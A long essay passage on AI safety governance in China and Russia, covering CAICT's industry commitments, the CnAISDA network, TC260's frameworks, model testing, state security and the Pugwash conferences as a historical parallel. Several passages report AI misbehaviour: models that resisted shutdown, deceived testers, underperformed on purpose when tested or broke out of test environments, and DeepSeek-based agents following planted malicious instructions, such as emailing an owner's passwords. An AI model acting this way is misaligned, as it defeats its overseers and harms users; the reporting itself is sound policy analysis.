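Concordia AI reported that CAICT asked the signatories to describe by 15 March 2025 how they were carrying out the commitments, including how their safety teams were structured and which datasets they used for testing. CAICT referred them to two American documents based on danger thresholds, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and encouraged them to share their own methods of evaluating risk. So CAICT's staff knew that the Chinese text lacked such thresholds and wanted companies to look at them.

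In July 2025, 18 companies published 43 examples of what they had done to meet the six commitments, in areas such as safety teams, risk baselines, attack-testing and emergency response. One example from each company for each commitment would have made 108, so the companies either left many commitments blank or shared a few favourite examples. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed the commitments.

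CAICT's report also described individual companies' work. Tencent built a tool that scans 30 kinds of AI software components for known flaws. iFlytek checked the code of its training platform and attacked its own interfaces to find weaknesses, and China Mobile issued internal guidelines on AI risk. These measures are useful, and most are good cybersecurity that a bank or an airline would also want. On the limits developers should set for their models, the report used Alibaba's product checks for personal data, content, model security and intellectual property as its example of ordinary compliance, but its example for frontier risks was OpenAI.

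Huawei retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to be safer and published figures on its performance. The retrained model blocked politically sensitive content almost every time in ordinary use, but only about 40 percent of the time when users disguised their requests through role play or coded language, according to Business Today's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe AI model launched by Huawei with focus on safety* (2025). Its overall defence score was 83 percent. Huawei was unusually frank in publishing the 40 percent figure. The results concern political content, toxic speech and incitement to crime, so a foreign scientist can learn little from them about whether the model would help someone make a pathogen.

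CAICT explains in its report that a small safety team can hardly change a large company, because the team usually belongs to one business unit while AI safety also involves the legal, research and IT departments. CAICT also proposes using test environments and cooperation with third parties to confirm that what companies disclosed is true and effective, which implies that nobody had confirmed this by January 2026.

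In early February 2026, 13 companies made a separate set of commitments, organised by the alliance, on the safety of AI agents. On 2 April the ministry and nine other bodies issued final measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees and review projects, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). A company that had formed a safety team under the 2024 commitments would have found this duty easier to meet. Singer described the same sequence for algorithms and deepfakes, where a voluntary text came before the rule.

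### The scientists' network

Chinese scientists were meanwhile building a second channel, CnAISDA. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest account of it and draws on dozens of interviews. CnAISDA's main figures are Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council, China's cabinet; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All four already had connections abroad and access to officials at home. Yao told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that humans had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

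Their opportunity came in November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit, which China also attended. In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference said they would like a Chinese institute. In July, the Communist Party's Central Committee set a goal of creating an AI safety supervision system. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some described themselves that way on their websites. Zeng founded an institute for the city of Beijing, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a national network.

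The network launched in February 2025 with eight founding members, so no competing institution had to lose out to another. The members are Tsinghua, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three state-supported laboratories, CAICT, and another research centre under the industry ministry. Fu said the government supported CnAISDA. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, later confirmed this publicly, but nobody has explained how the relationship works.

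CnAISDA can give foreign institutes a single Chinese contact and pass its members' advice to officials, but it cannot require a company to hand over a model. Singer and colleagues reported in June 2025 that it had no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and that its website was only in English. Its British counterpart had started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. Some CnAISDA members, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, test models, but they already did so before the network existed.

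CnAISDA's influence at home is harder to judge. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Singer and colleagues suggest that the scientists may be influencing the leadership's thinking. The timing fits, but Xi Jinping and his advisers could have reached the same view from many other sources. Singer and colleagues also think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to secure a place in international discussions. The network's name supports this, since "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

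### The framework of July 2025

CAICT brought the two channels together on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Yu and representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other bodies presented CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which adopted and extended the alliance's December 2024 text. Under a new seventh clause on international cooperation, signatories should join global discussions, share their experience in identifying and preventing risks, and help narrow the gap in AI skills between countries. The sixth clause now also covers the misuse of AI in frontier fields and high-risk situations.

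The revision also dropped the text's only reference to losing control of a system. The sixth clause of the 2024 version asked companies to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and the 2025 version does not. Editors may simply have shortened the clause, and CAICT's benchmark and its 2026 report still cover the subject. The report describes experiments in which models resisted being shut down or deceived their testers, and the models it names there are OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Still, a foreign scientist who read in the press that the framework added frontier risks would probably not guess that it also dropped the reference to control.

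The preamble also differs slightly. Self-discipline is the basis for winning the trust of the international community in the English version and the key to winning the trust of society in the Chinese. Neither version has thresholds or a promise to stop.

At the same conference, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of CnAISDA, went much further. With Concordia AI, it published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* for monitoring and managing the risks of the most advanced systems, and the two organisations tested Chinese and foreign models against it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes this as a significant step because Chinese evaluators had previously done little on strategic deception or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, so Chinese and British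 researchers can run the same tests and compare results without an agreement between their governments. However, the framework does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, and it is easier for a laboratory to publish a demanding framework than for a company that has to release a product every few months.

### What outside testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing office, evaluated DeepSeek's models on 19 benchmarks in 2025. The best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's best. GovConExec reported a result more important for safety: agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. An attacker could plant such instructions in a web page and make the agent email its owner's passwords to a stranger. CAISI belongs to a government that competes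 with China, and the commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI, so tests that others can repeat would be preferable. Still, the choice of questions alone cannot explain so large a gap.

CAISI later found DeepSeek V4 Pro to be the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes tested the model before Moonshot had published the weights for anyone to download, which was unusual for a Chinese model.

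CAISI found that answers from an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, were heavily censored in Chinese, about as much as those of the most censored DeepSeek model, but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot's engineers had evidently worked on what the model was allowed to say to Chinese readers.

Ratings of company practice are low. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks, had seven experts, including Zeng Yi, grade nine companies on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). They used evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows some of the scores, which use the American grade scale, where a C is worth 2.0 and an A 4.0.

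| Company | Pledge signed | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seoul | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| Meta | Seoul | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Seoul and AIIA | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | AIIA | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | Seoul | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | AIIA | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
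| Mistral | Seoul | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Z.ai and DeepSeek had both received a D in the previous edition, in December 2025, and Alibaba's grade did not change. All three Chinese companies failed on plans for existential safety, as did every other company except Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None of the three has published a safety framework. The reviewers thought the three companies' ratings reflected Chinese regulation more than the companies' own initiative, and said that relying on government guidance as a strategy for highly advanced AI was "complete passivity". They praised Z.ai for being more open than the other Chinese companies and the only one of them to answer the survey, and Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

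The index probably underrates Chinese companies a little, because it gives credit for joining several voluntary schemes, including the Seoul commitments and the European Union's code of practice, but not the AIIA commitments. That omission could not explain an F for risk assessment, which depends on the tests that companies run.

The grades also do not line up neatly with country or pledge. Mistral, a French company, signed at Seoul but came last, and the reviewers were still asking it to publish a full framework. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally near a danger threshold. A Chinese negotiator could fairly point out that some signatories have backed away from the Seoul text's promise to stop, which the AIIA left out.

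Models may also be improving unevenly. Concordia AI, which runs its own platform for monitoring frontier risks, announced in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were getting better while protection against loss of control had stagnated (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*).

### Is any of this serious?

The sceptical article in AI Frontiers, by the team behind the long study of CnAISDA, is milder than its title suggests. The team thinks CnAISDA could become important but found that it had so far taken little substantive action. Their evidence is that CnAISDA lacks resources, that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments (the July 2025 framework), and that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul text had done what they promised in it.

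A reader published an objection to the point about DeepSeek. The reader argued that companies had not signed the second round because it was only the alliance's plan for follow-up work, and that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first round.

The documents support the reader's conclusion better than the reader's description. The July text is a complete set of seven commitments for companies to follow, not a work plan. But the members of CnAISDA launched it, and they are universities, laboratories and research centres. CAICT's announcement lists no company as a signatory and describes disclosure and testing as future steps. Unless the researchers had seen another list, they could not infer DeepSeek's attitude from its absence. CAICT also counted 18 companies disclosing 43 practices, so the first round had not simply lapsed.

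The point about the Seoul signatories has held up much better. They promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Sixteen months after that deadline, the Future of Life Institute could not find one from Z.ai, the first Chinese company to sign. Publishing one is feasible, since twelve companies worldwide did so in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), though implementation has been mixed.

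On this evidence, CAICT is serious about getting companies to organise, test and report, and the companies have cooperated. There is much less evidence that any of them would delay a profitable model because of a catastrophic risk. A framework with thresholds from Alibaba or DeepSeek would change that assessment, as would published results for each company on the frontier part of CAICT's benchmark.

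The deeper objection is that a developer could keep its promise to test every model before release by checking mainly for forbidden political answers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that ten of the 17 original signatories contributed to a national AI safety standard that puts threats to the Party's "core socialist values" at the top of its list of risks. That standard calls for attack-testing, as the companies' commitments do.

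## How state security decides what counts as AI safety

A Chinese list of AI safety risks can begin with threats to the Party's values partly because the word *anquan* means both safety, as in a bridge that will not collapse, and security, as in a state that its enemies cannot undermine. Writers can separate the two by adding a qualifier, as in *guojia anquan* (national security), but without one, readers have to decide which is meant.

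### One word, several meanings

TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. The bilingual cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) translates *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The chapter on principles opens with a "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" view of *anquan*, a stock phrase of Chinese foreign policy in which diplomats translate the word as "security". A few lines later, the framework describes *anquan* as a bottom line that protects people's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and the survival and development of humanity.

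TC260's framework includes two very different concerns in its list of risks inherent in AI. One is models that deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions, which Western safety researchers would recognise as a risk. The other, two pages later, is countries using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. An American official would call those controls trade policy, and quite possibly a safety measure.

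Suppose British and Chinese scientists sign a statement promising that their countries will warn each other of serious AI *anquan* incidents. The British scientists have in mind a model that copies itself to outside servers. An official in Beijing could think the promise also covers a chatbot that spreads a banned account of the 1989 protests. Both sides would be interpreting the statement in good faith, so the drafters would need to list examples.

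Translators also have some freedom to render *anquan* as "safety" or "security". In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for oversight of AI *anquan*. Concordia AI noticed that the official English version used "safety", where translations of some earlier documents had used "security". The resolution itself grouped AI with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, as a matter of national and public security.

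### What a chatbot must pass

The CAC and six other government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023. Anyone who offers the Chinese public a chatbot or an image generator must register it, in a process that Concordia AI compares to a licensing regime. The developer tests the model against a bank of questions, and officials get access to the model before release so they can check the results. The CAC's provincial office and then its national office must approve the model. By the end of 2024, developers had registered 302 systems.

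The questions follow a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. It lists 31 risks, and the first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, split the country or damage its image. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The developer needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

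To pass, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 percent of a separate set it ought to answer, which includes questions on China's political system, history and national heroes. A developer therefore cannot pass by making the model refuse every political question. The model should, for example, decline to write a leaflet for Tibetan independence but still explain how the National People's Congress works.

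The same document lists deception, self-replication, and help with cyber and biological attacks, but only as long-term risks that developers should bear in mind. China's first national standards on AI security, finalized in 2025, also cover only current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. Chinese regulators already have access to models before release and the power to block them, which many Western safety advocates want. The regulators use this access and power mainly to check the content of models' answers. They could add questions about pathogens or power grids without a new law.

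However, the rules have a large gap, because they apply to companies that provide AI services and exempt research and the open-sourcing of models. A company must register a chatbot for users in Chengdu but can publish the weights of the same model worldwide without that approval. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* summarises a *Science* article by Chinese legal scholars and industry experts, including one from DeepSeek and one from Alibaba, who present the exemption as good for innovation. They also acknowledge that people could misuse open models in extreme ways and suggest more caution with the most advanced ones.

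### How the larger dangers entered

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was the first official Chinese guidance to include loss of control over AI. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the framework raised the possibility that a future AI could obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The second version, released in September 2025, added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control a governing principle.

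The second version also warned that extremists and terrorists could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). TC260 proposed keeping sensitive data in these fields out of training, and using circuit breakers and a "one-click" control for AI systems that escape control. It proposed much less against the misuse of open models, asking only that developers assess more carefully how security flaws spread from one model to others built on it.

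The third version came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. TC260 worked on it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. The preface describes AI as already showing signs of improving itself and raises the question of whether its speed and direction could exceed human foresight. A box recounts industry reports of models that refused to shut down, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. A nine-page appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents. The introduction to the framework's principles calls for work on shared norms against AI's catastrophic risks, but makes innovation and development the first priority.

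None of this is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told the state broadcaster in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use the framework as a yardstick for judging companies. He also expected users to trust companies that follow it. Guidance can also become firmer quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published a draft plan of supporting standards four months after the framework's first version, and sought drafters for a standard on grading risks ten days after the second. The Straits Times reported that the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines in May 2026 under which developers of agents should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.

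China's emergency planning has taken up the new concerns unevenly. According to Concordia AI, the government replaced its 2005 emergency response plan in February 2025 and listed AI among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. In September, TC260 published a practical guide for companies on responding to AI incidents. It sorts incidents into harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and grades them on four levels. One example of the most serious level is AI misinformation widespread enough to threaten national security. The guide has no category for a system that escapes its operators' control, although TC260 had warned of that risk a week earlier. A company whose agent began copying itself could still use the guide's procedures for suspending a service and alerting the regulator, but would have to decide alone how serious the event was.

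### Russia asks whose model it is

Russian policy starts from technological sovereignty. The government's 2023 concept for technological development defines this roughly as national control of critical technologies, with the country's own lines of development and the means to produce goods from them. The AI law of July 2026 applies the idea to chatbots by creating categories of "sovereign" and "national" models, based on where a model comes from and whether it conforms to official values. The law doesn't require anyone to check whether a model could help a teenager write malware, and a Russian model that could would easily meet the origin requirement.

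Chinese regulators also want domestic chips and models, but they have published a long list of technical dangers in TC260's framework. Russia has no public equivalent. The clause on self-improving AI in the AI Alliance's voluntary Code is still the closest that Russian guidance comes to addressing loss of control.

The security services take a direct part in Russian research on AI security. In 2024, with the digital ministry's support, a research consortium formed around the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and the Academy of Cryptography, a state body with close ties to the Federal Security Service (FSB). Researchers of this kind typically study whether an attacker could poison a model's training data, steal the model or plant a back door in it. Their work is valuable for safety because a system that slipped out of control might exploit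 many of the same weaknesses. But because it focuses on attackers, it does not cover a model that pursues the wrong goal without outside interference.

Such a consortium is an awkward partner for a foreign safety researcher. Its specialists may be the Russians best placed to understand attacks on AI models, but they work alongside people whose job is to break foreign codes.

Russia has resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons for years, and neither it nor China has offered to limit its own drones. Russian diplomats argue that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. They prefer to discuss them in Geneva, under a convention that works by consensus, so any member can block a treaty. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the dangers of these weapons by 152 votes to 4, with Russia, Belarus, India and Mali against. China abstained in the earlier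 committee vote. Concordia AI reported that a Chinese vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, later warned the Security Council about an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and urged the major powers to act responsibly.

### Who may travel and who may talk

State security also decides which people a foreign scientist can meet. In early 2025 American media, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain an executive to gain leverage, as Canada had detained Huawei's Meng Wanzhou in 2018 at American request. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. According to other reports, some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. The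 Chinese government published no such rule, so it is hard to say how many people were affected.

In that same season, though, a group of senior Chinese figures travelled to the Paris AI summit to launch CnAISDA. Andrew Yao gave a keynote speech, and Fu Ying spoke at another event, according to Concordia AI. The contrast suggests that who can travel depends on what they know. A professor with an international reputation can go abroad and speak about extinction, while an engineer who knows how an unreleased model behaved in last month's tests is more likely to stay at home. Foreign safety researchers would learn most from that engineer. Meeting in Shanghai or Singapore avoids part of the problem, but the engineer is still subject to Chinese law there.

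Since July 2023, China's counter-espionage law has covered documents and data "related to national security and interests" as well as formal state secrets. Test results showing that a Chinese model can attack power grids might easily fall under it. A researcher who emailed them to a colleague in London, even with good motives, would be taking a serious personal risk.

Russia has gone much further in punishing scientists. Since 2022 the FSB has arrested several specialists in hypersonic flight, meaning flight at more than five times the speed of sound. Three of them worked at the Khristianovich Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk. A fourth, Vladislav Galkin, taught at Tomsk Polytechnic University and had worked with one of the three, Valery Zvegintsev. Courts convicted all four of treason after trials behind closed doors:

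| Scientist | Sentence | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Anatoly Maslov | 14 years | 2024 |
| Alexander Shiplyuk, the institute's director | 15 years | 2024 |
| Valery Zvegintsev | 12½ years | 2025 |
| Vladislav Galkin | 12½ years | 2025 |

The cases reportedly concerned contacts and publications abroad, including a conference in China, Russia's closest major partner. Shiplyuk maintained that the information in question was freely available online. Colleagues wrote in a 2023 open letter that the institute had checked the scientists' papers and talks for secrets before publication, and that they themselves no longer understood how to do their jobs. The trials were secret, so outsiders cannot test the evidence. Whether or not the evidence was sound, if an institute's clearance cannot protect an author years later, the prudent choice for other scientists is to avoid foreign contact altogether, even without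 a ban.

Those men worked on a subject with an obvious military use, and there is no sign of a similar series of cases against Russian AI researchers. But Russia already uses AI in drones, so a civilian paper on machine vision can be hard to distinguish from a military one. A foreign colleague who asks a Russian researcher for unpublished results could unknowingly put that researcher at risk of prosecution.

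The United States has also put pressure on scientists with foreign ties. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that led to charges against several academics. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of concealing links to China, then dropped the case a year later. The penalties were much lighter than in Russia, and defendants could win in open court. But the effect was similar, in that some American scientists of Chinese origin became wary of working with colleagues in China.

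### A regime's own reason to worry

State security's influence could also work in favour of safety. An authoritarian government that tolerates no rivals may have its own reason to fear AI that nobody can control. Sheehan and Singer come close to this view when they list, among the Party's fears, that AI could escape human "and therefore the party's" control. Xi Jinping has raised the subject himself. In a July 2026 speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he called for constant refinement of "measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, chose its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, but Xi's words come from the official text of his speech.

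Scholars have also used the security argument. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, Lu Chuanying, an international relations specialist at Tongji University in Shanghai, argued in a Party-run journal that existential risks from AI belong on the national security agenda. He also told an audience at Alibaba that these risks were more critical than national and military security. China Daily quoted a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory who described the framework as guarding national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival together. Linking existential risk to national security gives worried scientists a respectable reason to raise it with officials.

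China's rules fit badly with the theory that fear for the regime drives its policy on runaway AI. The compulsory tests concern content, while loss of control appears in guidance. If the theory were right, one would expect binding rules against loss of control at least as early as the binding rules on speech. The Party also fears China falling behind other countries. Concordia AI reported that an essay from a research centre with close ties to the security authorities listed this among AI's risks to national security. In 2025 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, complained that advanced nations were trying to block others from catching up. This fear gives the government a security reason to build AI faster.

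"Control" is ambiguous too. A model that obeys the censors may look controllable to a propaganda official even if it deceives its engineers about its abilities. China's official warnings about losing control of AI can also be explained without a special theory about dictatorships. Experts at a state laboratory in Beijing who commented on TC260's first framework quoted the Canada-based neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and democratic governments signed similar language at Bletchley Park in 2023. The regime's fear is therefore probably real, and useful for getting officials to listen, but it is a poor guide to what Beijing will restrict. A refusal to register a Chinese model because it was too good at hacking would be much stronger evidence on that question. In Russia, it is doubtful that officials would even listen, since they talk far more about dependence on foreign models than about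 machines that escape control.

### What gets through

The pattern is easiest to see subject by subject.

| Subject | Does it pass? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by terrorists or criminals | Yes | TC260's second framework covers weapons knowledge; Ma Zhaoxu called for cooperation at the UN |
| Loss of control | Yes in China, barely in Russia | All three TC260 frameworks and Xi's 2026 speech; one clause in Russia's voluntary Code |
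| Nuclear command | Yes in China | Xi and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons |
| State surveillance | No | TC260's privacy risks concern how developers and AI services handle data |
| The state's own military programmes | No | Russia's Code covers only civil uses; Chinese diplomats discuss military AI in general terms |
| Outside audit | In part | Chinese standards allow third-party assessment of companies, but Beijing has not proposed independent monitors inside them |

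State security tends to allow a subject when the danger comes from a terrorist, a machine or a foreign power, and to block it when outsiders would have to examine what the state does. Nuclear command fits this pattern even though the weapons belong to the state, because the 2024 agreement was a promise that gave nobody the right to inspect anything. A speech on human control gives no such right either, and the 2026 understanding on human involvement in military decisions is similar.

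The official position on outside audits is mixed. The Straits Times reported that under Chinese standards, outside bodies and security researchers would test and audit open models. TC260 criticises closed models, the kind the leading American companies sell, because outsiders find them hard to check. Moonshot has already let outsiders test Kimi K3. So a foreign scientist can reasonably ask a Chinese company for an independent test of a product. But asking to see how the police or the army use the same model would end the conversation, and might harm whoever arranged it.

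An American version of this table would have some of the same gaps. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Two months later, in a General Assembly committee, the United States and Russia both voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons. Congress, the courts and the press can examine American programmes in ways that have no counterpart in Moscow or Beijing, but this does little for foreign delegates. A Chinese delegate who asked how the National Security Agency uses AI would learn no more than an American who asked about the Ministry of State Security.

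## How the Pugwash conferences carried ideas to governments

During the Cold War, the Communist Party decided which Soviet scientists could meet Western colleagues, told them what to argue and expected a report when they came home. Those scientists still spent years discussing nuclear weapons with Americans. The Soviet government later took up two ideas from the discussions: sealed instruments that could detect secret nuclear tests, and a treaty limiting defences against missiles. Historians disagree about how much the scientists contributed to either decision.

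### From a manifesto to a conference

On 9 July 1955, in London, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement that he, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed. The signatories believed the hydrogen bomb had put humanity in "universal peril", and they called on scientists to "assemble in conference". Kraft and Sachse (2020) note in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* that only one signatory, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the Soviet bloc.

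Russell had also sent a draft to a Soviet physicist, Dmitri Skobeltsyn. Skobeltsyn sent a cautiously friendly reply, which the Presidium of the Party's Central Committee approved, and asked for a meeting to edit the text. The meeting never took place, and no Soviet scientist signed. The historian Fabian Lüscher traced the Soviet response through the archive of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020).

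Western physicists had wanted a conference with Soviet colleagues since Stalin's death in 1953. Joseph Rotblat, the British physicist who later ran Pugwash, recalled in Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* that he and an American colleague had an agenda ready by 1955. But he credited Russell with starting the movement.

In October 1956 Russell met Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy, in the Welsh village of Chirk. Russell explained that participants would come as scientists, not politicians, and would leave disputed political questions off the agenda. Then he asked what Topchiev thought of events in Hungary, where an uprising against Soviet rule had begun two days earlier. Topchiev replied that he could not say, because no Soviet newspapers were available and the English ones contradicted each other.

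The first conference took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who had an estate there, paid for the conference. Twenty-two scientists came from ten countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union.

A small Continuing Committee issued invitations to the conferences, often on a colleague's recommendation. Participants attended as individuals, in Rotblat's words "representing nobody but ourselves", and talked in private. They then took what they had learned to officials they knew. The organisers looked for Western scientists from the political left and right, and wanted some of them to have government connections because good ideas would otherwise not reach governments.

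Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the kind of participant the organizers wanted. He was on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee when he attended the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Canada in 1958. When he returned, he told the committee and the president that a ban on nuclear tests would not endanger American security. Three years later he became President Kennedy's science adviser.

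Not every adviser was so receptive. In March 1960 the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, who led the American group, tried to interest Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, in the conferences. Kistiakowsky answered that he was "not at all sure" of their value.

### How the Party managed its delegates

The Central Committee's Presidium approved the Soviet delegation to the first conference. It included three scientists: Topchiev, Skobeltsyn and the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin. The fourth member, the translator Vladimir Pavlichenko, also monitored the meeting for the KGB. Topchiev was a natural choice as leader because he had belonged to the Party since 1932 and had been a deputy minister for higher education.

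The delegates travelled with written instructions. For Lac Beauport these ran to twelve pages and tried to anticipate almost every turn the discussion might take. Lüscher quotes from the instructions for three early conferences:

| Conference | What the Soviet delegates were to do |
|---|---|
| Lac Beauport, spring 1958 | Mobilise scientists against nuclear weapons and tests; point to the launch of Soviet satellites as the start of a new era; present civilian nuclear installations as harmless |
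| Kitzbühel and Vienna, September 1958 | Get the participants to condemn American and British actions in the Middle East; publicise Soviet scientific achievements |
| Baden, near Vienna, summer 1959 | Insist on a fast and permanent end to all tests; rebut Western doubts about controls and about underground and high-altitude explosions |

The idea that Pugwash participants represented only themselves was partly a fiction, and the Western participants knew it. When Topchiev opened the Kitzbühel conference by reading a telegram from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, some of them took it as proof that the Soviet scientists simply repeated their government's position.

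After each conference the Soviet delegates reported to the Academy, and through it to the Party. They needed to show that they had followed their instructions, or they might not travel again. The participants' public statement on the 1960 Moscow conference described a "cordial and constructive atmosphere", but the Soviet delegates' internal report described arguments with the Americans from the beginning and named the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty as one of the people who provoked them.

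But the Party also listened to people it had chosen and vetted. At Lac Beauport the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists should discuss disarmament unofficially. Topchiev took the suggestion home. In June 1958 he proposed it to Khrushchev jointly with Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic programme, and the minister responsible for nuclear weapons. The Presidium approved it on 17 June. The meeting did not happen that year, but Topchiev kept promoting the idea, and the first one took place in Moscow in December 1960.

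Topchiev also chose how to present foreign ideas to the Soviet leadership. In October 1959 he passed the Central Committee a paper in which Szilard argued that the two sides could live with a balance of terror, each able to destroy the other's cities. Topchiev summarised it as a "cynical price list of cities" and advised against publishing it. His superiors learned what an important American thought, but Topchiev had to make clear to them that he disagreed. An engineer at a Chinese or Russian company who reports a foreign colleague's proposal to a ministry may have to do the same.

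Nobody knows much about what the delegates said at dinner or on walks. Lüscher acknowledges this gap, which limits what anyone can conclude from the instructions. The instructions show what the Party wanted delegates to say in the conference room, and the delegates' reports show what they wanted the Party to believe. A scientist could have followed his instructions in the formal sessions and spoken more freely outside them, and he would have had good reason to leave those private conversations out of his report.

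### Sealed boxes and the test ban

A test ban is worth signing only if each side can tell whether the other is cheating. An explosion in the air leaves fallout that other countries can collect, but an underground explosion produces tremors much like those of a small earthquake. Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government suspected that the inspectors would be spies. When experts from both sides met to discuss the seismic evidence in 1959, they interpreted the data along national lines, according to an article in Physics Today.

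The 1962 proposal aimed to gather more evidence with fewer foreigners. Engineers would seal automatic seismic instruments in a box that would show any tampering, and install it in the country under suspicion. The box would record tremors unattended, and international staff would have access to it. If stations in Norway and Turkey both picked up an ambiguous tremor in Soviet Central Asia, a box a few hundred kilometres from the source could help establish the tremor's depth. A tremor that began fifty kilometres down must be an earthquake, because nobody can dig that deep to set off a bomb.

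Pugwash held two conferences in England in 1962, one in Cambridge from 25 to 30 August and another in London in the first week of September, according to the private *Notes on COSWA IX and X* (1963). In *Pugwash 1962*, Dyson (1962) described the Cambridge meeting as small, informal and devoted to disarmament. Three American and three Soviet scientists who attended that year proposed what newspapers and politicians came to call the black boxes.

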